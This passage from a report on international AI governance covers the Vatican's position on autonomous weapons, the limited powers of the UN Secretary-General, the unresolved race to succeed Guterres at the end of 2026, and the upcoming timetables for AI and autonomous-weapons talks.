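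The campaign may have influenced the Vatican, which supported a ban on killer robots years before Leo's election. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) presents the encyclical as building on the Church's earlier appeals. But the Vatican also sponsored a pledge on the ethics of civilian AI in 2020, and Pope Francis asked for a binding treaty on AI in general in his peace message for 2024. The Church could apply its own teaching on human dignity to both autonomous weapons and AI in general, so it did not need the campaign to connect them.

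### The end of Guterres's term

The UN Charter calls the Secretary-General the organisation's "chief administrative officer". He can publish reports, appoint advisers, bring a threat to peace before the Security Council and invite governments to talk. But he has no vote, and only governments can negotiate and join a treaty. His 2026 deadline was a goal he proposed to states, so Russia did not break a promise to him by blocking negotiations. President Trump answered his appeal on general AI on the day of Guterres's last address to the Assembly, saying the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI.

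Guterres has said he has "no power" in the face of such rivalries, according to DCNews' *Cine îi ia locul lui Guterres la ONU?*. His term ends on 31 December 2026, and he has declined to stay on temporarily, as Patrika's *UN को नहीं मिल रहा नया बॉस!* reports.

On 1 December the Security Council still had not agreed on a successor to António Guterres. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development agency, led the tenth informal vote with 11 in favour and four against, according to Enikos' *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Two permanent members had opposed her in the ninth, and either could veto her appointment. Massoud (2026) notes in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?* that the Charter has no rule for a deadlock. There is therefore no new Secretary-General whose views on the treaty or AI governance could be compared with his.

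Rafael Grossi, who runs the International Atomic Energy Agency, came second in the ninth vote but lost that place by the tenth. He has experience with the kind of inspections that a pause in frontier AI would need, though as Secretary-General he could not make states accept them. The next Secretary-General will inherit separate timetables for AI governance and autonomous weapons. The Global Dialogue on AI is due to meet in New York in May 2027, and the CCW's experts have until 2028 to recommend what legal form an instrument on autonomous weapons should take.
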